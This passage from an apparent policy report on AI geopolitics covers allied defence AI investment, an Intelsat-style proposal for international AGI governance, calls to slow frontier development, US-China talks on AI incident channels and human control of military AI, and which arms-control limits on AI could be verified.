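American military spending may lead friendly countries to invest as well. Bego argues that governments increasingly see reliance on foreign AI as a weakness, and that rising defence budgets give them the money to reduce it. Steady military orders can help a small AI industry grow, and its skills then spread to civilian work. Bego cites the precedent of Silicon Valley, where Cold War contracts paid for much of the early technology. She sees growing defence AI industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine.

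These countries are unlikely to build the best frontier models this way. Defence-technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. That is about 1 per cent of what the four largest American data-centre builders planned to invest in 2026. Bego's argument fits drones and battlefield software much better. It would also be stronger if investors lost faith in expensive frontier models and put their money into cheaper open ones, which she thinks could happen. She calls her forecasts speculative and accepts that the United States and China are still firmly ahead.

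More capable allies would help the United States against China, but only if their systems worked together. Bego worries that each country will build its own incompatible systems. A German drone that can't pass a target to an American missile battery adds much less than its price suggests. Stronger allies would also narrow America's lead over them, which matters to American companies that sell to them but hardly at all to the defence of Taiwan.

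Washington has given other countries reasons to want their own AI. According to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later. Any government thinking of running its hospitals or cyber defences on American models could see how quickly it might lose access to them. Trump mentions allies only once in the June memorandum, where he asks the State Department to share intelligence findings on foreign AI with them.

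William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a closer partnership in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). From 1964, the United States and its partners built a worldwide system of communications satellites through Intelsat. Comsat, a private American company, managed Intelsat and at first owned 61 per cent of it, and foreign governments or their telephone companies owned the rest. The United States kept control in the early years, its partners shared the cost and the service, and few of them had reason to build a rival system. A similar body for AI would train very advanced models with money from several governments and companies, and share the benefits among its members.

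The United States couldn't earn much from a satellite telephone service without foreign partners, because calls need customers at both ends. This helped Intelsat, but an AI partnership would lack that advantage, since an American company can sell a model on its own. The leading AI companies are also worth trillions of dollars, and their shareholders would want a great deal in return for joining. The allies' best leverage is the supply chain, since the United States can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines from the Netherlands.

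A partnership could calm or provoke China. If members had real votes, they might restrain the United States, which would reassure Beijing. If the partnership's main purpose was to keep China out, Beijing would have more reason to build its own. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. This was a fairly clear but small case of counter-investment, and the Western system remained much larger. An AI partnership would be failing if its members kept paying for separate models that did the same work, or moved to Chinese open-weight ones.

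### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow how fast they make AI models more capable. He wanted outside evaluators to work within the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call to slow down. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. The same day Stanley told an audience in Washington that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

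Stanley's objection applies to a slowdown that China doesn't join. Suppose American developers worked at half speed for six months while Chinese developers kept their usual pace. The Americans would make three months of progress and the Chinese six, so a lead of six and a half months would shrink to three and a half. If Chinese developers depend on following American work, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink less. Either way, two or three such slowdowns could use up the lead.

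Calling Amodei's whole proposal unilateral is misleading, because he asked for cooperation with other countries. "Disarmament" is also an odd word for it. Stanley's examples of military AI included contracting, intelligence and logistics, and the Pentagon could keep improving all of these with existing models, which many units have yet to learn to use well. A country could therefore slow the development of new frontier models while still fielding existing ones, and its lead in military systems might even grow in the meantime.

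The company leaders have interests too. A slowdown would help a company that feared a rival's next model, and a large company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a small one. The Pentagon has a budget request to defend. We can't judge from these interests whether the risks are serious, but they are a reason to ask for specific proposals that someone could check.

### What the talks with China have produced

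Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, and he left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said this round of trade talks included the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

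After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". Five days after the American announcement, Hegseth announced his plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Chinese officials could reasonably have wondered whether the dialogue or the command mattered more.

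In November Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have announced the results of a separate November session. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

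Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed, when they met in Shenzhen the day before, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. If a general ordered an invasion and his drones then chose their own targets for a month, that would break the broadest version but satisfy the narrowest, because a human launched the operation. Until the two governments write the agreement down, each can follow whichever version it prefers.

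The talks have not reduced the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

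### Which limits could be checked

Governments are more likely to keep a promise if the other side can see whether they have broken it. Violations are harder to detect with AI than they were with missiles, because software can change overnight and leaves no trace that a satellite can photograph.

| Limit | What the other side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No giant training project | Buildings, power supply and large chip orders | What the chips are doing, and runs split across many sites |
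| Warnings about AI incidents | Whether a warning came before or after an attack that crossed the border | Incidents that stayed inside one country |
| Tests before a model's release | How a public model behaves once it is out | Military models, and tests that a company skipped |
| A human decision before a weapon fires | Published rules and some exercises | The setting in the weapon's software |
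| Human control of nuclear launches | Very little | Almost everything |

The limit on autonomous weapons is the hardest of the newer promises to check. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its code, and the owner could change that code after an inspection. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, and they offered no way to check it either. Such promises may still help if each government wants to keep control of its own weapons anyway. They also give an officer in either country something to cite when a superior wants to remove the requirement for human approval.

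A limit on giant training projects is easier to check than a limit on small targeting models, which could run in a shipping container. Berg and Ho's national project would need a power supply too large for any government to hide for long. Inspectors would need access to the buildings to learn what the chips were doing, and neither country has offered it. Even without inspections, each country could see whether the other was building something far larger than its ordinary commercial data centres.

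The United States could therefore promise not to start a national project as long as China does not start one either, while it keeps buying secure computers, tests and drone defences. It would give up little by promising this now, because Congress has approved no such project. For the same reason, China might refuse to give anything in return.
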